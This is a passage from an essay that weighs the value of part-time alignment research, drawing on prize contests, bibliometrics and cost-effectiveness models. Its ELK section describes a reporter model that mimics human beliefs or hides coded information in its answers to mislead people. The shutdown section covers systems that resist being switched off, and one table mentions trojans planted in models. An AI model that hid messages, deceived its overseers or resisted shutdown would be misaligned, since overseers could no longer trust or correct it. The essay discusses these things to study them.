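Anybody could enter the AI Alignment Prize, which ran for four rounds from November 2017 to the end of 2018. Christiano funded it, and Slepnev ran it with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. They asked for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment and accepted blog posts as well as papers. Two later contests set narrower problems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes in early 2022 for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, and the AI Alignment Awards of 2023 covered two other open problems.

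A LessWrong page lists the number of entries and awards in each round of the AI Alignment Prize. The table leaves out honourable mentions in the later contests.

| Contest | Entries | Prizes | Share of entries that won | Prize money | Average prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | about 40 | 6 | 15% | $15,000 | $2,500 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 37 | 5 | 14% | $15,000 | $3,000 |
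| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | 12 | 2 | 17% | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| ARC's prize | 197 | 32 | 16% | $250,000 | $7,800 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 | 6% | $61,000 | $8,700 |

About one in six entries won a prize in ARC's contest and, across all rounds, in the AI Alignment Prize, compared with one in seventeen in the AI Alignment Awards. These rates depend a good deal on the organisers. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano raised the prize money for the first round of the AI Alignment Prize from a planned $5,000 to $15,000 because they liked the entries so much (*Announcement*, 2018). In that contest's last round, the rate rose to 40%, largely because so few people entered.

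A prize also shows only that the judges liked an entry, not that another researcher later used it. Roughly one in six entries struck an expert as worth a few thousand dollars, but many of the entrants were not amateurs, and the chance of a decisive idea must be far lower.

### Who won the AI Alignment Prize

The organisers gave the winners' affiliations in the first two rounds. Three of the eleven awards went to people they described as unaffiliated: John Maxwell and Alex Mennen in round 1, and Alex Zhu in round 2. Together they received $5,000 of the $30,000. The judges did not like Maxwell's overall proposal but found the philosophical ideas around it intriguing. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) praised Zhu's posts for framing several problems well and for starting a surprising amount of good discussion.

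Most of the other awards went to staff of research institutes. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, both at MIRI, each won in both rounds. Over all four rounds, 14 people shared the 17 awards, and Garrabrant, Kosoy and a student named Alexander Turner won or shared eight of them. Dai, who was living on his own money, won a second prize in round 4 for posts on neglected safety problems.

The word "unaffiliated" does not show whether Maxwell, Mennen or Zhu had a job, savings or a grant. The organisers also did not publish the affiliations of people who lost, so a success rate for outsiders cannot be worked out.

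Some readers complained that the prize paid for work that would have happened anyway. In round 2, for example, the first prize went to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who both had research jobs. Someone replied that trying to reward only additional work would push every winner to pretend the prize had prompted theirs.

The prize sometimes made a difference, though mostly to professionals. Garrabrant said his winning post from round 1 had been sitting in a drafts folder, one-fifth written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it otherwise. Kosoy, whose research agenda won round 3, said much the same. One amateur wrote that the first results had prompted them to put real effort into alignment, because they took the prize as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from people like them.

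That effect seems to have worn off. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) allowed more time for round 4 after entries dropped to 12, but the number fell again. Slepnev attributed the early interest to novelty. One entrant guessed that about 30 people had tried early and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce. If that is right, three-quarters of the first round's entrants tried once or twice and stopped, but nobody surveyed them to check.

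### Hours behind a winning entry

Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize in January 2019 (*Announcement*). In the discussion that followed, a reader who had looked through 16 of the awards could not find a winner with a full-time project outside alignment. The reader had not entered because they had a job and a winning entry seemed to need about a month of work. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, which would take 16 weeks at ten hours a week.

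Turner replied that he was an exception. During round 3 he was researching molecule design and finishing his coursework, and in his spare time he developed an entry on "whitelisting", which limits an AI system's side effects by giving it a list of the kinds of change it may make. He estimated that he spent 5 to 10 hours a week on the idea over a few months. He also thought about it on walks, in the shower and in class when bored.

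Turner had the central idea within an hour of starting. Another researcher had pointed out that such a system might also try to stop everyone else from changing things, and a second post in the same entry dealt with this flaw. He says he found a solution after about five hours, then spent three hours formalising it and five on the presentation. The entry won $2,500.

Turner's case is better evidence about part-time work than the careers of Dai or Slepnev because he gave a figure for his hours, which is well within the range of 5 to 20 a week. But he gave it from memory some months later, and he was a graduate student who could submit the same work as a statistics project. He also wrote part of it for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). By the time he won a first prize in round 4, he was a former CHAI intern (CHAI, 2019).

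No other entrant seems to have reported hours in this detail, so the contests cannot show how output changes as hours increase. Turner's account suggests that the time needed to develop a small idea can vary widely with what the researcher already knows. He took thirteen hours to repair a known flaw in a proposal he already knew. Someone who first had to learn the proposal would have needed much longer.

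### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's contest set a single problem, the one about tampered security cameras. The cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model that ARC calls the predictor forecasts what they will show. The designers want to train a second model, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. A reporter that ARC calls a "direct translator", which gives the true answer, does perfectly on those cases. So does a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person watching the cameras would believe. The two disagree when somebody has fooled the cameras, and in those cases nobody can supply correct answers for training. The problem is to find a training method that favours the direct translator.

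Christiano and colleagues treat this as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker tries to describe a possible situation in which the method would produce a human simulator. One such situation is enough to defeat the proposal.

According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had already published. It offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. The smaller prizes did not require originality, because ARC mainly wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

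The largest prize the Alignment Research Center awarded was $20,000, so apparently no proposal met the higher standard. It spent $274,000 in total, including $1,000 for each of 24 honourable mentions. That is about $8,600 per prize for the 32 prizes, or $1,400 per proposal received. These figures exclude the judges' time, and they don't show that some entrants drew on others' ideas. One winner asked the Alignment Research Center to give a quarter of his prize to someone whose earlier comment had helped him.

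Several proposals contained tricks or counterexamples new to ARC, and the organisers were surprised by how good the entries were. But most entrants explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the proposals were more alike than it had expected. ARC's list of winners groups 29 entries by approach, and 16 of them proposed some version of rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI system with a task, on the theory that true answers are more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs.

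The counterexample to this approach is a reporter that hides information in its answers. An entrant could stop it from hiding information in its choice of words by allowing only "yes" or "no". But the reporter could still use a code when answering questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. It could then pass a lot of information to the other system while misleading people about the diamond.

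This amount of duplication is discouraging for a part-time theorist. Sixteen people or teams independently had an idea good enough for a prize, but the sixteenth added very little to what ARC would have had without it. A contest with one well-defined problem probably produces more duplication than ordinary research, where people choose their own questions. Duplication is also unusually easy to see in a contest, because all the proposals go to the same judges.

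ARC published the winners' names without their employers, so the proportion of outsiders is unknown. At least four winners were professionals: Demski worked at MIRI, and Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, who shared a prize, worked at DeepMind. Maxwell, whom the judges of the earlier contest had listed as unaffiliated, won again.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large philanthropic foundation at the time, would have won $15,000 for his proposals if he had not been on the board of the Alignment Research Center, which ran the contest. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, he had encouraged non-specialists to enter because the field was too new to require much reading and the contest asked only for the next move in a game. He still expected most people to spend more than half their time understanding the rules. He had also questioned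 the people drafting the ELK report as they wrote it, which few people with an unrelated job could do.

About a year later, a forum moderator guessed that people had put hundreds of hours into the problem, but knew of no new proposal that ARC had found incredibly promising. This evidence suggests that an open contest can find, within two months, a few dozen people capable of sensible work on a hard problem. This one did not find anyone who could solve the problem, but ARC's own staff had not solved it either.

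### A small theorem that won a prize

The AI Alignment Awards offered prizes for work on two problems, goal misgeneralisation and the shutdown problem. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. The shutdown problem is how to design a capable system that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short impossibility proof about shutdown. It concerns two requirements that a designer might reasonably want a system to meet:

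1. If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the system prefers the one with the higher expected payoff.
2. If one action has a higher expected payoff than another when shutdown happens, and also when it does not, the system prefers that action. It ignores any difference in how likely the two actions make shutdown.

The second requirement is meant to make the system unwilling to pay anything to change its chance of being shut down. Snyder proved that no system can always meet both without having circular preferences. Four possible actions are enough to show the conflict:

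| Action | Chance of shutdown | Payoff if shut down | Payoff if not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

A has a higher payoff than B in both cases, so under the second requirement the system must prefer A to B. For the same reason, it must prefer C to D. B and C make shutdown equally likely, so under the first requirement it must prefer B to C, and likewise D to A. The system therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and has no best action.

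Soares, one of the judges, expected this to be a useful tool for analysing proposals, because anyone with a solution has to say which requirement it gives up. Checking the example takes a few minutes of arithmetic. Snyder's work is a good model for someone who can do research only in the evenings, although Snyder's working hours are not public.

The judges were more reserved about some of the other winners. Wentworth thought Thane Ruthenis, who had also won an ARC prize, understood one part of the problem unusually well, but he did not find the proposal itself particularly promising. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for theorems more general than earlier ones by Soares and colleagues and for a possible way around them. One prize went to an experimental paper by a team that included Anthropic researchers, so even in this contest amateurs were competing with laboratory staff.

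### Teams and solo authors

Contests provide a few hundred entries from one small field. Publication and patent data cover millions of works, but most of the solo authors are salaried academics. These data therefore provide evidence about working alone, but almost none about working part-time or without pay.

Most of science has gradually shifted from solo work to teamwork. Among 19.9 million articles in the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, over five decades, the average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 around 2000. Papers with more than one author received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000.

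In the 1950s, a solo author was more likely than a team to write one of the few most cited papers. By the end of the period, a team's paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. This counts against the idea that lone thinkers usually fail but produce most of the great successes.

Mathematics is the closest comparison for alignment theory, since neither needs much equipment. There too, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%, and at the end of the period team papers still had 67% more citations than solo papers. Split between two people, the smallest possible team, that is 0.83 times as many citations each as a solo author gets. By that measure the solo mathematician does slightly better, unless working together also lets people write papers faster.

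None of this shows that collaboration causes the difference. Better researchers may attract more co-authors, and people with more colleagues may get more citations for equally good work. Citations are also a weaker guide to quality in alignment theory, where researchers disagree about which problems matter and publish much of their work on forums.

### Do small teams have more original ideas?

Citations do not distinguish a paper that starts a new line of research from one that extends an old one. The disruption index attempts to do this. For a given paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is:

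D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If F is 30, B is 10 and R is 60, then D is 20/100, or 0.2. The idea is that people stop citing older work once a paper has replaced it. A score of 1 means that later authors always cite the paper without its predecessors, and −1 means that they always cite both.

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. It found that smaller teams' work was more disruptive, while larger teams tended to develop existing ideas. *SciSciNet*, which describes a public database of research, reproduced the pattern in 48.6 million publications. The larger the team, the less likely its paper was to be among the 5% most disruptive and the more likely it was to be among the most cited.

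This would support Wentworth's view that a field without a settled framework needs people working alone or nearly alone. But the index is seriously flawed, because a paper with a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its references, which increases B and R and so lowers the score. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) shows that scores fall over time simply because researchers publish more papers with longer reference lists. It also finds that team size has a remarkably small effect, which favours larger teams once a paper has eight or more authors.

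Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested how much the result depends on researchers' choices, such as how long to wait for citations. They ran 320 versions of the analysis. Small teams had a statistically significant advantage in 222 and large teams in 38. Small teams also had a significant advantage in 58 of the 60 versions that Leibel and Bornmann considered most defensible, all of which compare papers by the same author in teams of different sizes.

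That advantage is tiny, however. On average, a paper by two people scores about 5% of a standard deviation higher than a paper by seven. The gap between a typical author and one among the 10% most disruptive is about 30% of a standard deviation, so the individual author seems to matter much more than the size of the team.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, go further and reverse the finding. They randomly deleted references from team papers until the lists were as short as those of solo papers, and larger teams then scored higher on the original index. They also proposed a new measure that calculates D for one reference at a time and averages the results. In a sample of 47 million papers, the mean on this measure rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

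Huang and Xie checked their new measure against lists of recognised breakthroughs, including papers that won Nobel Prizes. On every list, the new measure ranks a randomly chosen breakthrough above a randomly chosen ordinary paper at least 94% of the time. The original index does so between 26% and 79% of the time.

This is strong evidence against the original index, but the replacement gives higher scores to work that is cited more. Suppose 100 papers cite one of a work's references, 1,000 cite the work itself, and 50 cite both. The score for that reference is (950 − 50)/1,050, or 0.86. If only 20 papers cite the work and one of them also cites the reference, the overlap is still 5% of the papers citing the work, but the score is (19 − 1)/119, or 0.15. Papers by teams and prize-winning papers get more citations, so the new measure could favour both for reasons unrelated to originality.

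Huang and Xie do not claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive, and their sample excludes patents and software. The safest conclusion is that the old advantage for small teams is too small and too sensitive to measurement to support a case for working alone. Any of these measures would also be hard to apply to agent foundations, because they require an established body of work that a new paper can replace and a citation record good enough to show the replacement.

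### Lone inventors and outsiders

Patents offer a more direct test of whether solitary work has more variable results. In 2010, Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming examined over half a million patented inventions. They found that people working alone were less likely than teams to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce a particularly poor invention. This was especially true of inventors who weren't affiliated with an organisation. Teams did better partly because their members had more varied experience and wider networks of collaborators.

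The result is evidence against the theory that most independents do worse than employees while a few do better than everyone, because lone inventors produced more poor inventions and fewer very good ones. *Revealing the Intricate Effect of Collaboration on Innovation* also finds that teams of inventors do better on average than solo inventors, measured by how often later patents cite theirs. But patents that several companies hold jointly do no better than patents held by one company. The benefit seems to come more from people working together than from institutions doing so.

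The comparison between patents and alignment theory is imperfect. A company usually decides whether an invention is worth the cost of a patent, while a lone inventor can file one for a hobby project, so lone inventors' poor results may partly reflect a lack of screening. Theorists who post on forums aren't screened this way either. But the advantages of varied experience and wide networks may well carry over to alignment theory, though a part-time theorist has less time to build such networks.

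Outsiders do much better when somebody else chooses the problem. The company InnoCentive posts scientific problems from corporate laboratories and pays for solutions. In 2010, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 of these problems, which had attracted more than 12,000 scientists. People were more likely to submit a winning solution the further the problem lay from their own field. Women also did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani linked to women's position outside the scientific establishment.

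These solvers were scientists from outside the problem's field. A chemist who solves a problem in biology brings years of training and different methods. This supports Wentworth's advice to use knowledge that other alignment researchers lack, but it is less encouraging for someone without specialised knowledge.

InnoCentive's clients also knew what a solution had to do, and they judged solutions without knowing who had sent them. ARC's contest and Snyder's half of the AI Alignment Awards came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Most of alignment theory does not, because researchers still disagree about what the problem is. An outsider's unusual background helps when there is a clear question and someone willing to evaluate the answer, but it is much less certain that it helps with finding the question.

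### An amateur result in mathematics

Aubrey de Grey, a biologist known for research on ageing, solved part of a famous mathematical problem in 2018 as a hobby. The problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians had known since about 1950 that the answer was at least four and at most seven. De Grey found a set of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with only four colours, so the plane needs at least five.

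De Grey had studied computer science and was experienced in technical work, but he held no position in mathematics when he improved a bound that professionals had failed to raise for more than sixty years. Other people could check the result by computer, and within about two months one of them found a set of only 553 points that also needs five colours.

His success shows that someone working in their spare time can produce an important result in pure theory, even on a problem that professionals have worked on for decades. But mathematicians had stated this problem precisely long before he began, they agreed that it was interesting, and a computer could confirm the answer. The error bound for natural latents is also a precisely stated problem whose answer a computer could confirm, but researchers do not agree that it matters. For the larger questions in agent foundations, a part-time theorist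 would have to supply the definitions as well as the proof, then persuade other people that both were worth reading.

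## How cost-effectiveness is estimated

A theorem that nobody reads adds nothing to the field, however good the proof is. Hours and talent are only part of what a theorist adds, so an estimate has to multiply several factors:

impact = useful hours × quality per hour × chance of use × share that would not have happened anyway − harm − time taken from others

Useful hours are the hours left after the theorist has kept up with the field. Quality per hour is measured relative to a funded full-time theorist, who scores 1. The chance of use is the chance that somebody builds on the work or changes their plans because of it. The result is expressed in "effective hours", which are hours of a funded theorist's work that somebody uses and would not otherwise have had.

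Because the factors multiply, one very low factor makes the whole estimate low. If someone's work has a 10% chance of being used, raising that chance to 20% adds as much value as doubling their useful hours, and a few emails to people who need the result may be enough to raise it.

Harm is the hardest term to estimate. In the discussion of *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), Yudkowsky argued that having a neutral effect is very hard, since even nonsense does harm by taking up attention. Michael Dickens, another commenter, believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise, and that more theoretical work would have been better. An amateur theorist is probably more likely to waste experts' time than to speed up AI development.

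A third commenter there cited default figures from the research group Rethink Priorities for a small project on AI misalignment. Under these figures, the project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and if it does have one, a 30% chance of making things worse. If those odds were the same for part-time and full-time theorists, they would shrink both totals without changing the comparison, so the example below leaves harm out.

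### Ten hours a week against a full-time post

An evening theorist works 480 hours a year and a funded full-time theorist works 1,920, or four times as many. If both spend 200 hours keeping up with the field, which is about what it takes to read the 65 theory outputs in Arb's review, they have 280 and 1,720 hours left for research. The full-time theorist therefore has about six times as many research hours.

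The remaining inputs are guesses. The evening theorist is assumed to do half as much per hour as one employed by an organisation, for lack of colleagues and long uninterrupted days, and to be half as likely to have the work used. But less of the evening theorist's work would have been done without them, because an organisation that loses a theorist can hire the next-best applicant. *When is AI safety research harmful?* also suggests that highly theoretical work is less likely than experimental work to be done by someone else.

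| Step | Evening theorist | Full-time post |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in a year | 480 | 1,920 |
| Minus 200 hours of keeping up | 280 | 1,720 |
| Times quality per hour | × 0.5 = 140 | × 1 = 1,720 |
| Times chance of use | × 0.25 = 35 | × 0.5 = 860 |
| Times share that would not have happened anyway | × 0.8 = 28 | × 0.5 = 430 |
| Minus other people's time | 5 | 25 |
| Effective hours | 23 | 405 |

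The row for other people's time assumes that funded theorists spend 20 hours checking the evening theorist's work and 100 hours supervising the full-time one. Each of those hours would otherwise have produced a quarter of an effective hour.

On these guesses, the evening theorist adds something useful, but the full-time post produces about 18 times as much in four times the hours, or more than four times as much per hour.

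The evening theorist would need about 101 effective hours a year to match the post per hour worked. They only need to make up for the time spent checking their work to add anything at all. The table gives the chance of use that each standard requires, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Quality per hour | Chance of use needed to match the post per hour | Chance of use needed to add anything |
|---|---|---|
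| 1 | 47% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 63% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 4% |
| 0.25 | impossible | 9% |

A part-time theorist can fairly easily be useful, but matching a paid theorist's productivity per hour is hard. The comparison depends heavily on the fixed hours spent reading each year. If the part-time theorist picks a narrow problem that needs only 50 hours of reading a year, someone of equal quality needs a 31% chance that their work is used, instead of 47%, to match the paid post. With 350 hours of reading, someone of equal quality would fall just short even if their work were certain to be used.

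The 80% share is also generous for popular problems, such as the one in ARC's contest, where sixteen winning proposals took the same basic approach.

### What unpaid work costs

In a January 2024 study of AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin used the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to estimate that funding an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. At that price, the full-time post above produces about 5 effective hours per $1,000, counting the cost of supervision. The evening theorist costs the field only about $830, for 20 hours of checking, and produces about 34 effective hours per $1,000, which looks almost seven times as cost-effective to a philanthropist.

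But the theorist also spent 480 hours on the work. If they could have earned $50 an hour after tax in that time, they gave up $24,000 over the year. Including that as a cost, they produce about 1.1 effective hours per $1,000, less than a quarter of what the post produces.

The theorist could instead have earned $24,000 and donated it. That would pay for 30% of the post, or about 120 effective hours, five times what the theorist produced. On these numbers, anyone who could earn and donate more than about $9.50 for each hour they would have spent on research would do more good by donating.

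Many people can't sell their spare hours. A salaried programmer usually cannot sell ten more hours a week, and a parent may have only scattered evenings that no employer would pay for. What people would otherwise do with the time also matters. If they would watch television instead, the field loses nothing when they choose alignment theory.

A donation may also achieve less than the cost of a research position suggests. In a comment on the camp study, a member of the MATS team argued that training and mentorship usually limit the number of new safety researchers more than money does. If so, donating $24,000 does not give the field 30% of another good theorist. Holton and Yagudin themselves could not tell whether the field was shorter of researchers or funding. An unpaid theorist is most valuable if it is shorter of funding, because the field gets extra research without paying another salary.

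Paid safety work is the other main alternative. In the example, a year in the full-time post is worth 405 effective hours after allowing for what the next-best applicant would have done. If a year of evenings spent studying or applying for jobs raised someone's chance of getting such a post by six percentage points, the expected gain from the first year of employment alone would match the 23 hours of research. This favours job preparation for anyone who wants a safety job and has a realistic chance of getting one.

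### When one idea could outweigh everything else

The example so far assumes every useful hour is worth about the same. People who believe in decisive ideas think a few hours are worth far more than the rest. Suppose a decisive idea is worth 100,000 effective hours, roughly what the full-time post produces in 250 years. The evening theorist still produces the ordinary 23 effective hours a year, but also has some chance of coming up with such an idea and getting it adopted.

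| Chance of a decisive idea in a year | Expected effective hours | Share that comes from the decisive idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,023 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 123 | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33 | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24 | 4% |

In the top row, nearly all the value depends on one guessed probability, so the careful estimates of reading time and quality hardly matter. In the bottom row, the decisive idea adds little to the total. Nobody knows which row is right, and the careers of Dai, Slepnev and Byrnes don't provide enough evidence to tell.

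Collecting better data would be slow. To be 95% confident that a researcher's chance of having a decisive idea in a given year is below 1 in 1,000, somebody would have to observe about 3,000 researcher-years without one. With 100 part-time theorists, that would take 30 years.

The full-time theorist might also have a decisive idea, so the comparison requires a guess about how much higher that chance is. If the chance rises in proportion to useful hours, it is about six times as high for the full-time theorist. With a large enough payoff, the evening theorist then produces about 65% as much value per hour as the full-time theorist, much better than before. But if decisive ideas usually require months of concentration, the full-time theorist's chance could be 50 times as high, and the evening theorist would do far worse.

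### Diminishing returns

As a field grows, each new person usually adds less, because others have already solved the easier problems. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* explains why total benefit may grow with the logarithm of the work done. For example, a field might have ten problems that take about a month each, ten that take ten months and ten that take 100 months, with the hard problems worth no more on average than the easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, the three groups take 10, 100 and 1,000 months, but each adds roughly the same benefit, so every tenfold increase in work does too.

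If B is the total benefit, R the resources invested and k a constant, Cotton-Barratt's rule is:

B = k × log(R) + constant

One more unit of work therefore adds about k/R, so doubling the work already done halves the value of the next unit. If we use the number of theorists as a rough measure of R, the 13th theorist adds about 3.6 times as much as the 46th and 7 times as much as the 91st. If the field has 45 theorists and Resolution hires 60 more, the value of adding another falls by 57%. This is one reason a part-time contribution in 2026 may be worth more than the same contribution in 2028.

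Returns may fall more slowly if people don't know which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt gives an example with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. As total work rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2.

The rule also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the next biggest, so it cannot be combined with the case for decisive ideas. It may also fail in the early stages of a field. Both limitations make it doubtful that the rule fits alignment theory, particularly if Wentworth is right that nobody has yet posed the main problem properly.

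*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post by Nikola Jurkovic, turns a logarithmic model into an estimate for one person. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Jurkovic assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that reaching it would lower the risk by 20 percentage points in total. With N people, the reduction in risk is:

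20% × ln(N) / ln(100,000)

Going from 350 people to 351 then averts 49 microdooms. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 technical researchers at active organisations, and by the same formula, adding one more averts 29 microdooms. Adding one person to its total of about 1,100, which includes people who work on policy and advocacy, averts 16.

Jurkovic calls the models extremely naive and also tries two others. The first assumes that risk falls linearly, by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, so each newcomer averts 10 microdooms. The second assumes that the current 350 people lower the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them do 90% of the good. Each person then averts 286 microdooms on average, but the median person averts only 31. A part-time theorist would again need to know where they fall in that distribution, which they cannot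 know.

That last model also divides a total among the people already there, so it estimates average rather than marginal impact. A commenter found the same problem in *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a 2022 model by Jordan Taylor. Taylor's model gave the alignment community a 10% chance of averting disaster in some scenarios and divided that by the expected number of researchers. This overstates what one more researcher adds, because 500 people surely have well over half the chance that 1,000 would have. On a logarithmic curve that starts with one person, 500 people achieve 90% of what 1,000 do, and the thousandth person adds only about a seventh of the average.

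### The cost of creating a new researcher

Holton and Yagudin's study of AI Safety Camp comes closer to a measurement. They looked up 101 participants from three online camps and found that 21 had first published AI research after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. From this, they estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so.

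The organisers had proposed annual budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 for about 100 participants. Combining the low budget with the low success rate gives $12,000 per new researcher, and combining the high budget with the high rate gives $30,000. The most favourable combination gives $6,000 and the least favourable gives $60,000. A year of grant-funded training cost about $53,000, which would be the cost per new researcher only under the generous assumption that every grant creates one.

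The camp's organisers commissioned the study from Arb Research for $10,000, according to a comment by one of them. Arb's directors had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, though the directors and the organisers could comment on a draft. The study discloses the commission and the directors' ties, and it includes figures unfavourable to the camp. Only 24 people answered a survey, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal. If none of the non-respondents had changed career, the rate would be 1.6% of all 249 participants, and a new researcher would cost $37,500 to $187,500.

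The study leaves out the participants' own time, so the camp looks cheap for the same reason an unfunded theorist does. If 100 people each spent ten hours a week on it for twelve weeks, they would put in 12,000 unpaid hours, or 1,200 to 2,400 for each new researcher. At $20 an hour, this adds $24,000 to $48,000 to the cost of each new researcher. The time is still a cost even though some of it produced useful research or skills.

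The same figures can be used to roughly estimate the value of other volunteering, such as leading a team at the camp. One organiser pointed out that the camp has a much lower bar for project leaders than MATS has for mentors. If an evening theorist led a team of four that did as well as the average, it would produce 0.2 to 0.4 of a new researcher. Even if a new researcher's work were worth far less than 405 effective hours a year, leading the team could easily be worth more than 23 hours of solitary research. But this depends on the camp being short of leaders and on the new researchers being good, and the study did not measure their quality.

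### Researcher-years and personal calculators

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published models that measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One year is 2,000 hours of work today by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The models weight other people and topics differently. For example, they count a professor as ten research scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of one.

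The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares running events for professional researchers with paying people directly to study trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. An introduction by the center adds results for student programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Per $1 million |
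|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event ranks as the most cost-effective because it costs about $15 a head and CAIS assumes it slightly changes what many researchers, including professors, work on for years afterwards. Nobody measured that change. CAIS calls its assumptions first-pass guesses, and it found that switching between two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change the results more than a thousandfold.

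The evening theorist's 480 hours equal 0.24 of a research year before any other adjustment. Multiplying by the topic's relevance to safety gives 24 research years for a topic with a relevance of 100, the weight CAIS gives to work on stopping AI systems from seeking power, and zero for a topic with no relevance. The choice of topic matters far more than whether the theorist works five hours a week or twenty.

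The models also treat research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, on the grounds that early work does more to shape a field. Under that assumption, 1,920 hours spread over four years are worth 26% less than the same hours in a single year. CAIS acknowledges that others think the most valuable work will need future models and ideas, in which case spreading the hours out loses less value.

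When a reader of the camp study pointed to CAIS's models, Holton tried to convert the study's results into the same units. The first estimate assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would do ten years of research, which gives 333 research years per $1 million. A commenter objected that with a 20% annual discount, even an endless career is worth only five years. Holton then applied the discount, counted only the half of new researchers who might become scientists, and got about 75. Allowing three years before each person starts work would halve that again, bringing the total drop to almost 90% over a few comments, with no new data about the camp.

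Newer calculators mostly estimate the value of one person's career. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* was an early interactive tool of this kind, based on a method of Cotton-Barratt's. In April 2026, Hazem, a first-year university student, tried to work out a minimum value from sceptical assumptions:

- A new researcher is 30% as productive as the average for two years and 70% as productive for the next two. These figures come from data on Norwegian academics.
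- Only 30% of the work would not have happened anyway.
- Each doubling of all safety research ever done lowers the risk of AI catastrophe by 5% of its current level.
- The risk of catastrophe is 0.75%.

The researcher has about 3.6 working years before human-level AI is expected to arrive, and contributes 1.7 quality-adjusted years to a total of about 15,000. Hazem concluded that this was worth as much as donating $5.1 million a year to the charities GiveWell recommends for saving lives at low cost. One reader answered that donations to AI safety would be a fairer comparison, and another thought that much less than $1 million a year in such donations would match the researcher's contribution.

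In May, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group had estimated the risk at 25%, not the 0.75% Hazem had attributed to it. Hazem could not remember where the wrong number came from, thought other inputs were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The correct figure is 33 times as high and would raise the result by a similar factor. In an ordinary budget, someone would usually notice an error that large because the total would look odd.

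*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, also from April 2026, gives a low and a middle estimate. The low estimate is about 40 years of life saved per year of work, assuming a 1% chance that 10,000 researchers cut the risk by 1% over 20 years. The middle estimate is about a million years of life saved per year of work, assuming a 50% chance that 2,500 researchers cut the risk by 5% in five years. The middle estimate is about 25,000 times the low one, and both are averages over the whole field.

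### Sharing credit for one idea

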